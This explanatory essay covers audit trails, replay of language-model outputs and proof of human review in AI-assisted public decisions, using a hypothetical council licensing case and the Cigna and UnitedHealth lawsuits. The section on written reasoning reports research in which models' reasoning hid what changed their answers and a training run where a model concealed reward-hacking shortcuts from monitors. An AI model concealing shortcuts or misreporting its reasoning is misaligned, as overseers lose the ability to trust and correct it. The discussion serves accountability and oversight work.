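*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that follows a model from the selection of training data through testing, launch and later incidents. It also records people's decisions. When a manager approves a model or waives a normal control, the entry gives the manager's name, the reason, the scope and any conditions. An inspector at the council could use the log to find out which version was running on 14 May, who had approved it for drafting refusals, and whether that approval was limited to simple cases.

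The judge in the scrapyard appeal would get much less from that log. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues favour hashes and redacted summaries of users' prompts and the model's replies, with pointers to fuller logs held elsewhere. The judge would need the fuller logs to see the draft with two fire notices. Ojewale and colleagues accept a related limit in their example of a bank chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators can establish the version, settings and approvals from the log, but still have to interview staff to understand why the customer got that advice.

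Nakrani starts with a single conclusion and works backwards. AuditWeave records six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, an inference (a model producing an output), a decision, and an attestation, in which a person signs off on an earlier event. Each event links to the ones it depended on, so the owner's lawyer could trace the refusal to the draft, the draft to the summary, and the summary to the file.

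The scheme has no event type for a person reading a page or editing a draft. The officer's discovery at page 187 is the council's best evidence of independent judgement, and someone would have to record it under a category meant for something else. The scheme also assumes that people record events honestly when they happen. In Nakrani's tests, recording an event automatically took about 22 millionths of a second, so almost all the time needed for a full record goes into the notes that the officer has to write.

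Canadian federal departments must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire of 106 questions, before each automated decision system goes into use. This includes systems that only support a human decision. The questionnaire covers audit trails as part of procedural fairness. Departments must say, among other things, whether the trail will identify the exact version used for each decision, the authorised decision-maker and any overrides.

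These questions overlap with several of the twelve fields, but the answers describe a system in general. A department that scores at least 80% on the safeguard questions has its risk score reduced by 15%. Someone whose application fails can't tell from that score whether the department kept an audit trail in their case.

The scrapyard record would need elements of several schemes: a lifecycle log for the council's AI tool, linked events for the individual decision, and the officer's own notes.

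### Too much to read

A record that contains all this may go unread. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, and that reviewers will need tools to summarise and filter them. A council that wanted to hide the fact that the noise appendix went unread could disclose it in the middle of 4,000 pages of logs. The ICO tells organisations not to overwhelm the people affected with technical detail and vast amounts of text. TechTarget says businesses should keep the practical evidence of how a decision was formed but needn't document every internal calculation.

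Long forms also encourage stock answers. The format that Brandes tested came with example records from five unrelated kinds of work, and they all used the same wording about how to challenge a decision.

The best reply is a short, plain summary in which each statement points to the evidence for it. For the scrapyard, it could read:

> The licensing officer refused this application on 14 May at 16:05 because of one fire-safety notice (file, p. 182) and noise at night (file, p. 94). A language model summarised the file and drafted the reasons (outputs 1 to 4). The officer corrected the number of notices from two to one (change 3) and deleted a reference to an appeal decision that did not exist (check 2). The officer did not read the appendix to the noise survey (file, pp. 96–131).

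A judge can read this in half a minute and go straight to the noise appendix. Software can assemble part of it. Given a conclusion, Nakrani's library lists the events behind it in reading order, one per line, and shows whether the log passes its tampering check.

The summary can leave out an important fact, just as the model's summary of the file did, so the officer should write or check it when signing the refusal. If the council's lawyers write it after the appeal arrives, it becomes another set of after-the-fact reasons. The council should also supply an index of everything in the record, so that the owner's lawyer can look for items the summary left out.

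## Recording and re-running what the AI did

A council that kept no copy of a model's draft may offer to run the recorded inputs through the model again. This works well for simple scoring software. If a benefits office calculates its risk score with a fixed formula, anyone who has the formula and the claimant's data will get the same score every time. A different score means that somebody changed the data, the formula or the record. With a language model, a different output is normal and usually doesn't mean that anyone changed anything.

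### Why a second run gives a different answer

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same input gives the same text.

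Re-running the same request often doesn't reproduce the original answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent a model the same request for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The model was Qwen3-235B, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but each token depends on the ones before it, so the texts diverged from there.

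The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

The order changes because a server handles many users' requests together, in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give a small example with four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the chip may split the sum between two processors and compute (a+b)+(c+d). When it holds four requests, each processor has enough to do and adds a+b+c+d in sequence. The two results can differ in their last digits. That matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer contains many near-ties. In one run that Qi, Reviriego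 and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, examined, a token's score slipped from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step and a rival token overtook it. (That request was running alone, and the culprit was a component of the chip maker's software, so batching isn't the only source of the problem.)

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server's calculation is repeatable if the input includes the whole batch. To replay a request exactly on a shared server, the council would therefore need information about strangers' requests in the same batch, which it has no right to see.

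An inspector who treated every mismatch between a recorded output and its re-run as a sign of tampering would make many false accusations. Qi and colleagues repeated requests while varying the other requests in the same batch, and with ordinary batching only 52.59% of the paired outputs matched. Perhaps few of these differences would affect a decision. In a separate test of 188 requests that asked a model to call a software function, two produced a different call. That rate, about one in a hundred, is still not negligible for an AI agent that can send a letter or close a case.

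### The price of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the work down because the chip can no longer divide it up in the fastest way. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test task that took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the fix, about 62% longer.

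Other engineers have since reduced the slowdown. Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The mode also let users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that runs above temperature zero could be repeated. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Commercial services might hesitate to use such a mode because one request that needs exact repetition can slow down the others in its batch. In one test, *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single such request cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

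The newest designs keep the fast arithmetic and control the shape of the batch. CoRun processes each prompt by itself and then pads the group of answers in progress to a constant size. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the earlier type of fix. BlockLock, from November 2026, holds the shape constant for the requests that need protection, and one version added less than 1% to the running time of standard batching. *Vosti* (2026) gives a formal proof that, under stated assumptions, the software will repeat itself. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, and the falling overhead supports that.

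None of this helps much if the hardware or software setup has changed. CoRun's guarantee holds only for the same type of chip, version of the low-level software, number format and division of the model between chips. BlockLock's guarantee also depends on a fixed batch size. The scrapyard owner's appeal came to court nine months after the refusal, so to replay the draft exactly, the council would have to keep the model file and all the software for that long, and find the same kind of chip. It could do that with a model on its own servers, but if it rented the model, it would depend on what the supplier had kept.

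Even an exact match proves less than it seems to. If a replay reproduces 1,000 tokens without a single difference, the text very probably came from that model and those inputs. But an employee could have run the model in January and slipped the output into a log dated 14 May. The replay would match perfectly, because it contains no information about when the first run took place. (There are also cryptographic ways to prove that a given model produced an output, which belong with other forms of attestation.)

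### Models and sources that have moved on

Suppliers update their models and eventually withdraw them, after which replay is impossible. The organisation using the model may also alter the system. Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* notes that model updates and changes to the prompt (the instructions given to the model) or infrastructure can alter the Home Office's asylum tools. The Home Office (2025) evaluated its summarisation tool in pilots that ended 16 months before the rollout. Nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether officials now use the version it evaluated.

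A replay can also differ from the original run because the documents the AI searches have changed. If the council in the scrapyard case revised its noise policy in the autumn, a replay in February would retrieve the new text, and the model might legitimately draft different reasons.

An outsider may be unable to attempt a replay. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office refused to disclose the prompt for its asylum summaries. In October 2026 Illingworth rebuilt the prompt from public information, sat the asylum interview himself, and ran the summariser 100 times on that same interview to show how the summary changes between runs.

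This is a sensible experiment for someone without access to the real system, and it addresses a real risk. If a fact appears in only some summaries of an interview, whether an official sees it there depends partly on chance. But the rebuilt prompt is a guess, and the real one might contain an instruction, such as "list every period of detention", that makes the summaries more consistent, or a length limit that makes them worse. It is also unclear which model the government uses, because Illingworth found no published government document that names it. The temperature setting is unknown too, and one interview can't represent thousands of claimants with interpreters and painful histories.

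His runs are therefore evidence about summaries made in roughly this way. They can't show how often the Home Office's tool drops a fact, or what it dropped for a particular claimant. The Home Office could measure the rate by running its own tool 100 times on each of a few dozen old transcripts, and publish the results. Finding out what the tool dropped for a particular claimant would require the saved summary.

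### What a hundred replays can establish

Suppose the council had asked its model to recommend either "grant" or "refuse", had kept the inputs but lost the answer, and could show that the system hasn't changed. The council re-runs the model on those inputs 100 times and gets "refuse" 93 times.

The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate, using the standard Wilson formula for proportions, is about 86% to 97%, so any rate in that range would fit the result reasonably well. The council now has a fair estimate of how the system tends to answer on this file, but it still doesn't know which answer the officer saw on 14 May. If the true rate is 93%, seven runs in every hundred produce "grant", and the owner's lawyer will ask whether the officer saw that answer and ignored it. Running 10,000 replays would give the rate to within about half a percentage point, but it wouldn't show which answer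 the officer saw.

The calculation also assumes that the officer asked once. An officer who wanted the model to recommend "grant" could have asked ten times, with about a 52% chance of getting that answer at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰). If the log holds only the answer the officer liked, it is misleading about the model's advice, even though the recorded answer is genuine.

Replays are better for testing a record than for replacing one. If the log contains "grant" but none of 100 replays produces it, the AI probably produces "grant" less than 4% of the time. An inspector would then have good reason to ask how the entry got there, although the mismatch doesn't prove forgery.

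### What cannot be regenerated

The council must therefore store every output word for word. The instructions, retrieved passages, version and settings may also have changed by the time of the hearing, but the full record of the scrapyard decision already has fields for them. The settings should include the seed, if there was one. Storing things that anyone can recompute from this material, such as a comparison of the draft with the final letter, is convenient but not essential.

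Storage is a weak excuse for not keeping these records. The 240-page file is about 700 kilobytes of plain text, and each draft adds a few kilobytes. A model the size of Qwen3-235B takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter (one of the numbers it learned in training), not counting the software and chips needed to run it. Keeping an answer therefore takes far less storage than keeping the model that produced it. The ability to re-run the model is still worth preserving where possible, because an inspector can then change an input and see what happens.

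### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out something that changed the answer. If a council saves it as an explanation of the recommendation, a judge might read it like an official's notes and miss that factor.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting an influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In most of these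 cases, then, a reader would have seen a plausible argument that left out what had changed the answer.

Those models are old, and quiz questions with planted hints are very different from a licensing file. But newer evidence suggests that the problem depends on how a developer trains the model, so it won't necessarily disappear as models get better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the answers. The model was taking shortcuts that earned a good mark without doing the task properly. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose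 from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Anyone monitoring that run by reading the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure was the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The council doesn't know whether its own supplier has been as careful and has no practical way to find out from the reasoning text.

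A saved transcript may leave out some of the model's computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) passes on a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. The more a model works this way, the less of its computation a transcript is likely to include.

Asking the model in February why it recommended refusal the previous May is worse still. The reply comes from a new run, possibly of a new version, that has been given the old answer. A court has even less reason to accept such after-the-fact explanations from software than from an official.

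The council should still keep the written reasoning, because it may contain important evidence. If it includes "applicants from this estate are usually unreliable", the owner's lawyer can put that to the council, which would find it hard to dismiss. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the estate played no part.

Changing the input gives a more direct test. Suppose an inspector deletes the owner's address from the file and runs the model another 100 times. The model now recommends "refuse" 60 times instead of 93. The drop is 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 44, so the address almost certainly affects the model's recommendation on this file, whatever its written reasoning contains. The inspector still doesn't know whether the address was decisive in the original run. But if the inspector controls the test, the finding doesn't depend on anyone's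 account of the model.

### Feature attribution

Organisations often explain a system's score by feature attribution, which divides the score among the facts that went into it. Two common methods are SHAP and LIME. Draft Annex 22, the European text on AI in medicines factories, would require feature attribution when a firm tests certain models.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. Take a fraud score that depends on whether a claimant missed a payment and whether they recently moved house. The typical claimant, who did neither, scores 30. A missed payment alone gives 50, a move alone gives 40, and the two together give 72. The missed payment adds 20 if counted first (50 − 30) and 32 if counted after the move (72 − 40), so SHAP credits it with the average, 26. By the same method the move gets 16. The explanation for a claimant who did both is then:

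> 30 (typical score) + 26 (missed payment) + 16 (moved house) = 72

With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations, so in practice the software estimates the averages from a sample. LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of the case, scores them all, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation.

The arithmetic looks objective, but someone had to choose the typical claimant. Suppose the office compares this claimant only with people who have also moved. The starting score is now 40, and the explanation becomes:

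> 40 (typical score) + 32 (missed payment) + 0 (moved house) = 72

The claimant, the model and the score are the same in both versions, but the move does not appear in the second. An office accused of penalising people who move often, such as refugees in temporary housing, would have reason to prefer the second version, and could publish it without giving any false numbers.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues made a similar argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). When the people who supply an explanation want a particular result, they usually also choose the method, its settings and the comparison data. Different choices give different explanations of the same decision, and generally no independent fact makes one of them correct. A claimant without access to the model can't check those choices, while a reviewer with full access can test the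 model directly and so has much less need of the explanation.

Developers can also design a model to deceive these explanation methods. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial ones that the methods generate. The resulting explanations pointed to harmless features.

The argument is convincing to a hostile reviewer, at least when the organisation under review produces the explanation. It is weaker when an inspector runs the method on a model the organisation has handed over, with a comparison group fixed in advance. The result still does not prove why the claimant scored 72, but it can show the inspector where to look. The drug company whose AI tool underrated problems at its packaging site needed several months of ratings to spot the pattern. An attribution showing that the tool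 gave heavy weight to the word "sterile" might have raised the suspicion in an afternoon.

The inspector would then have to confirm the suspicion by other means. In the benefits example, the inspector would pull the files of claimants who moved house and of similar claimants who didn't, then compare the two groups' scores and what officials did with those scores. If the files show a difference, the inspector can put them in the report and leave the attribution out.

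## Showing that a person made the decision

"A human reviewed it" is often the first claim a hostile reviewer attacks, because so much can depend on it. The court annulled the Quebec arbitrator's award because it found that he had let a tool make part of the decision, and the FDA told Purolea that a person must clear whatever its AI agents produce. An organisation in that position has a strong motive to say that someone reviewed the output, and the claim is easy to make.

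The usual evidence that a person made the decision is a signature or a ticked box, but an official can sign or tick without opening the file. This is also true of digital signatures.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over a signature of this kind involves a tool much simpler than a language model. Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a matching algorithm called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to compare the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. If the codes match, the software pays the claim; otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for denial.

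In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal Cigna documents about this process. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

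One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. Cigna sent him a letter, signed by a medical director, refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test on the grounds that it was not medically necessary. An independent reviewer later disagreed and Cigna paid. The letter's vague wording had made van Terheyden suspect that the medical director had taken little care, but the signature couldn't confirm or rule that out. The reporters' evidence came from figures that Cigna had collected for its own use, in the monthly scorecards it sent its doctors to show how fast they were clearing PxDx cases.

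Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It isn't artificial intelligence, but matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, after the patient has been treated, and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. These points bear on how much harm the process does, but the dispute is over whether a person reviews the claims where the codes don't match. Cigna said that medical directors do, while Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse does. A log of which patient files the doctors opened could settle much of this disagreement.

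Cigna could also argue that 1.2 seconds is long enough to confirm that two codes don't match. That may be true, but then the doctor is only confirming the software's result, and a doctor's signature on a letter about medical necessity suggests that the doctor did more than that.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) had six named plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna filed a doctor's affidavit, and the judge accepted that three of the six had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can't easily tell which process produced a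 denial letter, so a challenger needs a record of whether the tool was used before raising the question of human review.

A fourth plaintiff left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and two remain. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the two sides until March 2027 to argue whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date is 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether the doctors really reviewed the claims is probably a long way off.

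### Whether UnitedHealth's staff could disagree

A case in Minnesota depends on whether employees were free to depart from a tool's output. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, which uses data on past patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors when cutting off payment. Federal law blocked most of their claims, but the contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

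UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour at its subsidiary naviHealth. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. About 122 medical directors, all physicians, make every denial, without relying on the nH Predict tool. The coordinators use the tool to help schedule their reviews of a patient's stay, and after a review they either extend the stay or refer the case to a medical director. So even on the company's account, the tool can influence when a case reaches a doctor, and a log that starts when the doctor opens the file would not record that influence.

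The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the tool's output. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they asked for performance measures and disciplinary records to prove it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. If the target applied to individual patients, a coordinator with a 20-day projection would have had less than five hours' leeway.

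UnitedHealth objected that disciplinary files are private and only remotely relevant. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026), the judge refused to make UnitedHealth hand over every naviHealth employee's disciplinary file. But she ordered it to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. UnitedHealth must also hand over training materials and its AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict. It may withhold the tool's source code and the data and rules behind it.

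This seems the right choice for a dispute about who made the decision, because the code would show how nH Predict arrived at 20 days but not what happened to a coordinator who allowed 25 days.

Outcome figures are weaker evidence. The court notes a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool, and the plaintiffs say the rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022. Doctors applying a stricter policy could have produced the same rise. The "90% error rate" often quoted in news about the case is the share of *appealed* denials that patients won. Potter reports that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and those who did may well have had unusually strong cases. The litigation continues, and in August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum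 of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)).

### What the law counts as human involvement

Under European data protection law, too, a signature does not prove that a person made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect a person. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision.

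The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise, the agency could say that it decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The rate at which people depart from a score is therefore legally important, and an organisation that never measures it will struggle to rebut a claim that its decisions draw strongly on the score.

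The test under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, as a credit score does. The Act does not set a minimum reading time or list acceptable evidence, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

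EU regulators' 2018 guidance on the GDPR says that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

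### Five traces of a reviewer's work

Software can record several signs of whether a person really made the decision. Each sign has an innocent explanation as well as a damaging one, and an official who knows about the log can fake most of them.

| Trace | How an opponent would read it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent, against the length of the material | Nobody could have read it that fast | An official may have read it on paper, or left the window open over lunch |
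| Documents opened | The official never looked at the page that mattered | Opening a document is not reading it, and clicking through every file takes a minute |
| Edits to the AI's draft | No edits, so no thought | A good draft may need none, and anyone can move a few commas |
| Share of suggestions rejected | The official agrees with everything | The tool may usually be right, or a manager may have set a quota for rejections |
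| A view recorded before seeing the AI's | If there is none, the official simply adopted the AI's view | The official may have seen the output elsewhere, or may type "refuse" on every file |

Recorded times are most useful for showing what an official could not have done. The scrapyard file from the licensing example runs to about 115,000 words, which would take roughly eight hours to read at a typical adult speed. The officer requested the summary at 10:42 and refused the licence at 16:05. The owner's lawyer can therefore show that the officer could not have read the whole file between those times, though the times alone don't show which parts the officer skipped. If an official approves cases in batches, as Cigna's former doctors described, there is no separate time for each case. The log should mark the approval as a batch, because dividing the total time among 50 cases makes it look as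 if the official spent a moment on each one.

The content of an edit matters far more than the number of edits. Forty changes of wording would prove almost nothing, but the scrapyard officer's correction about the fire notices would be hard to fake without finding the withdrawal letter at page 187.

An official's early view is valuable only if the software hides the AI's output until the official has saved that view, and logs when the view was saved and when the output was shown. The note should also give a reason specific to the case. Records from separate systems also help, because someone faking the review would have to make them match. For example, the document store might show that the officer opened page 187 at 11:50, and the drafting tool might show the correction that afternoon.

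### How people respond to wrong advice

Even a thorough log of what a person looked at doesn't prove that they judged independently, because people who look carefully can still follow bad advice. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion automation bias.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. After ten practice scans, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists were qualified to sign a report and had looked at the scans.

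Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Both studies are small, and the advice in them was wrong much more often than a good current tool's would be. Reviewers might become even less watchful with a tool that is nearly always right.

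Making people commit to a view first seems to reduce deference to the AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs on 199 people, including one that asked for their own answer before showing the AI's. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so officials may resist them too.

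*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not make them slower. A council that has its officers record their own answers first gets better evidence that they decided independently, but they may also reject some good advice.

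### Planting known errors

A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the reviewer was careless or the tool was good. Suppose a council officer reviews 1,000 AI recommendations on routine licences, accepts 990 and correctly rejects ten. The lawyer for an owner who challenges a decision will call this rubber-stamping, and the council will reply that the tool is 99% accurate.

To find out, the council mixes in another 20 recommendations that it knows are wrong, without telling the officer which they are. The table compares two officers with the same acceptance rate, on the assumption that each catches real errors as often as planted ones.

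| | Careful officer, good tool | Careless officer, worse tool |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Real errors caught | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated real errors in total | 11 | 50 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 1 | 40 |

Someone who rejected 1% of recommendations at random would probably catch none of the planted errors, so catching 18 is strong evidence that the officer was checking. But because the test was small, the 95% interval for the officer's true catch rate is wide, from about 70% to 97%, and the officer may have missed as many as four real errors.

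The result also depends on which errors the council plants and how often. Twenty invented appeal decisions would test whether the officer looks up citations, but not whether the officer would notice a withdrawal letter missing from a summary. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A test packed with errors would therefore overstate how well the officer catches them in ordinary work. Airport security avoids this problem by occasionally adding fake weapons to X-ray images during ordinary shifts, so that screeners keep expecting to find something.

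A council that did the same would have to stop every planted recommendation before it reached an applicant. It should also give an outside body a hash of the answer key beforehand, or a suspicious reader will say it chose the 20 errors after seeing what the officer caught. Even then, a good score is evidence about the officer's usual work and doesn't show the scrapyard owner what happened on 14 May.

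### The objection from surveillance

Officials have good reason to dislike these records. A log that shows a judge how long an official spent on a page also lets managers see who is slow. Cigna's scorecards tracked speed, and naviHealth's reported target rewarded agreement with the tool. Similar measurements can push officials to rush or to agree with the tool, which is what a hostile reviewer suspects them of doing.

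Staff who know what the log measures will also act to look careful in it. They can leave files open, make token edits and reject the occasional suggestion. Targets make this worse. If the council told its officers to reject at least 2% of recommendations, the careful officer would have to reject 20 out of 1,000. The tool made only about 11 mistakes, so at least nine of those rejections would be wrong, each harming an applicant.

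The objection is strongest against continuous monitoring, such as recording keystrokes or screens, which is very intrusive and proves little. It is much weaker against having officials write a provisional view and a reasoned correction, because these are part of deciding and don't require anyone to watch them. The council could limit its log of document openings to the case being decided, withhold individual times from line managers, and release them when someone challenges the decision. Managers would be less able to spot a careless reviewer early from the log, but planted errors can help them do so without timing staff.

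## Logs that reveal tampering and omission

The evidence of how an official worked, such as when the officer opened page 187, comes from software that the official's employer controls. The scrapyard owner appealed in July and a judge heard the case in February, so the council had seven months to edit its log for 14 May. The owner's lawyer will suggest that it did. The council can build its log so that later edits by a dishonest clerk would show, but the same log may not reveal tampering by the council itself.

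### Access controls and hash chains

The simplest precaution is to limit who can change the log. The council can let its licensing software add entries and let officers read them, while giving nobody in the licensing team permission to edit or delete them. This prevents an officer from changing entries to hide a mistake, but the database administrator, who also works for the council, could still change them.

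In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edit leaves a trace. If someone changes entry 20, its hash no longer matches the copy inside entry 21. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 21, which then fails to match the copy in entry 22, and so on to the end of the log. Nakrani tested AuditWeave's chain with 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and swaps, and the check caught every one.

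Nobody in those tests repaired the chain after altering it. An administrator who changes entry 20 can recompute all the later hashes, and the log will then pass verification. Nakrani acknowledges this gap. AuditWeave took about four seconds to record 100,000 events, and rebuilding a chain of that length would take about as long.

Cutting off the end of the log is easier still. Suppose that at 16:30, after refusing the licence, the officer asked the model whether the noise ground was strong enough, and the council later deletes that final entry. Every remaining entry still matches the one before it, because the links only point backwards. The shortened log is identical to the full log as it stood at 16:29, so a check that would have accepted it then must accept it now. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), a design for filtering what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen, states that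 its own chain has this weakness and that its check accepts even an empty list. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain chain revealed the change at nine positions and missed it at the last entry.

### Signed entries

If the software signs each entry, an administrator who can edit the database but not use the signing key can't rebuild the chain. The council as a whole still has the key, though. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about individual AI decisions, lists among its limitations that a key holder can issue "a correctly signed false report".

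Much of the work on logs that an attacker might capture goes back to *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999). In the paper's method, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a tag, derives a new key by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the logging machine at noon finds only the noon key, so they can forge the afternoon's entries but can't change the morning's without detection.

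This protects the council from intruders better than it protects the owner from the council, because the council controls the machine from the beginning and could copy the starting key before the software erases it. Shared keys also create a problem in disputes, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the owner's lawyer held the key, the council could accuse the lawyer of forging the log. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the lawyer would need only a public key to check them, and that key can't produce signatures.

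### A proof for one record among eight

An outsider who wants to hold the council to one version of events needs evidence taken from the log before the dispute began. Copying every record each day would be expensive and would expose other applicants' files. A Merkle tree instead reduces the whole log to a single hash, called the root, and lets the council give a short proof that the log contained a particular record.

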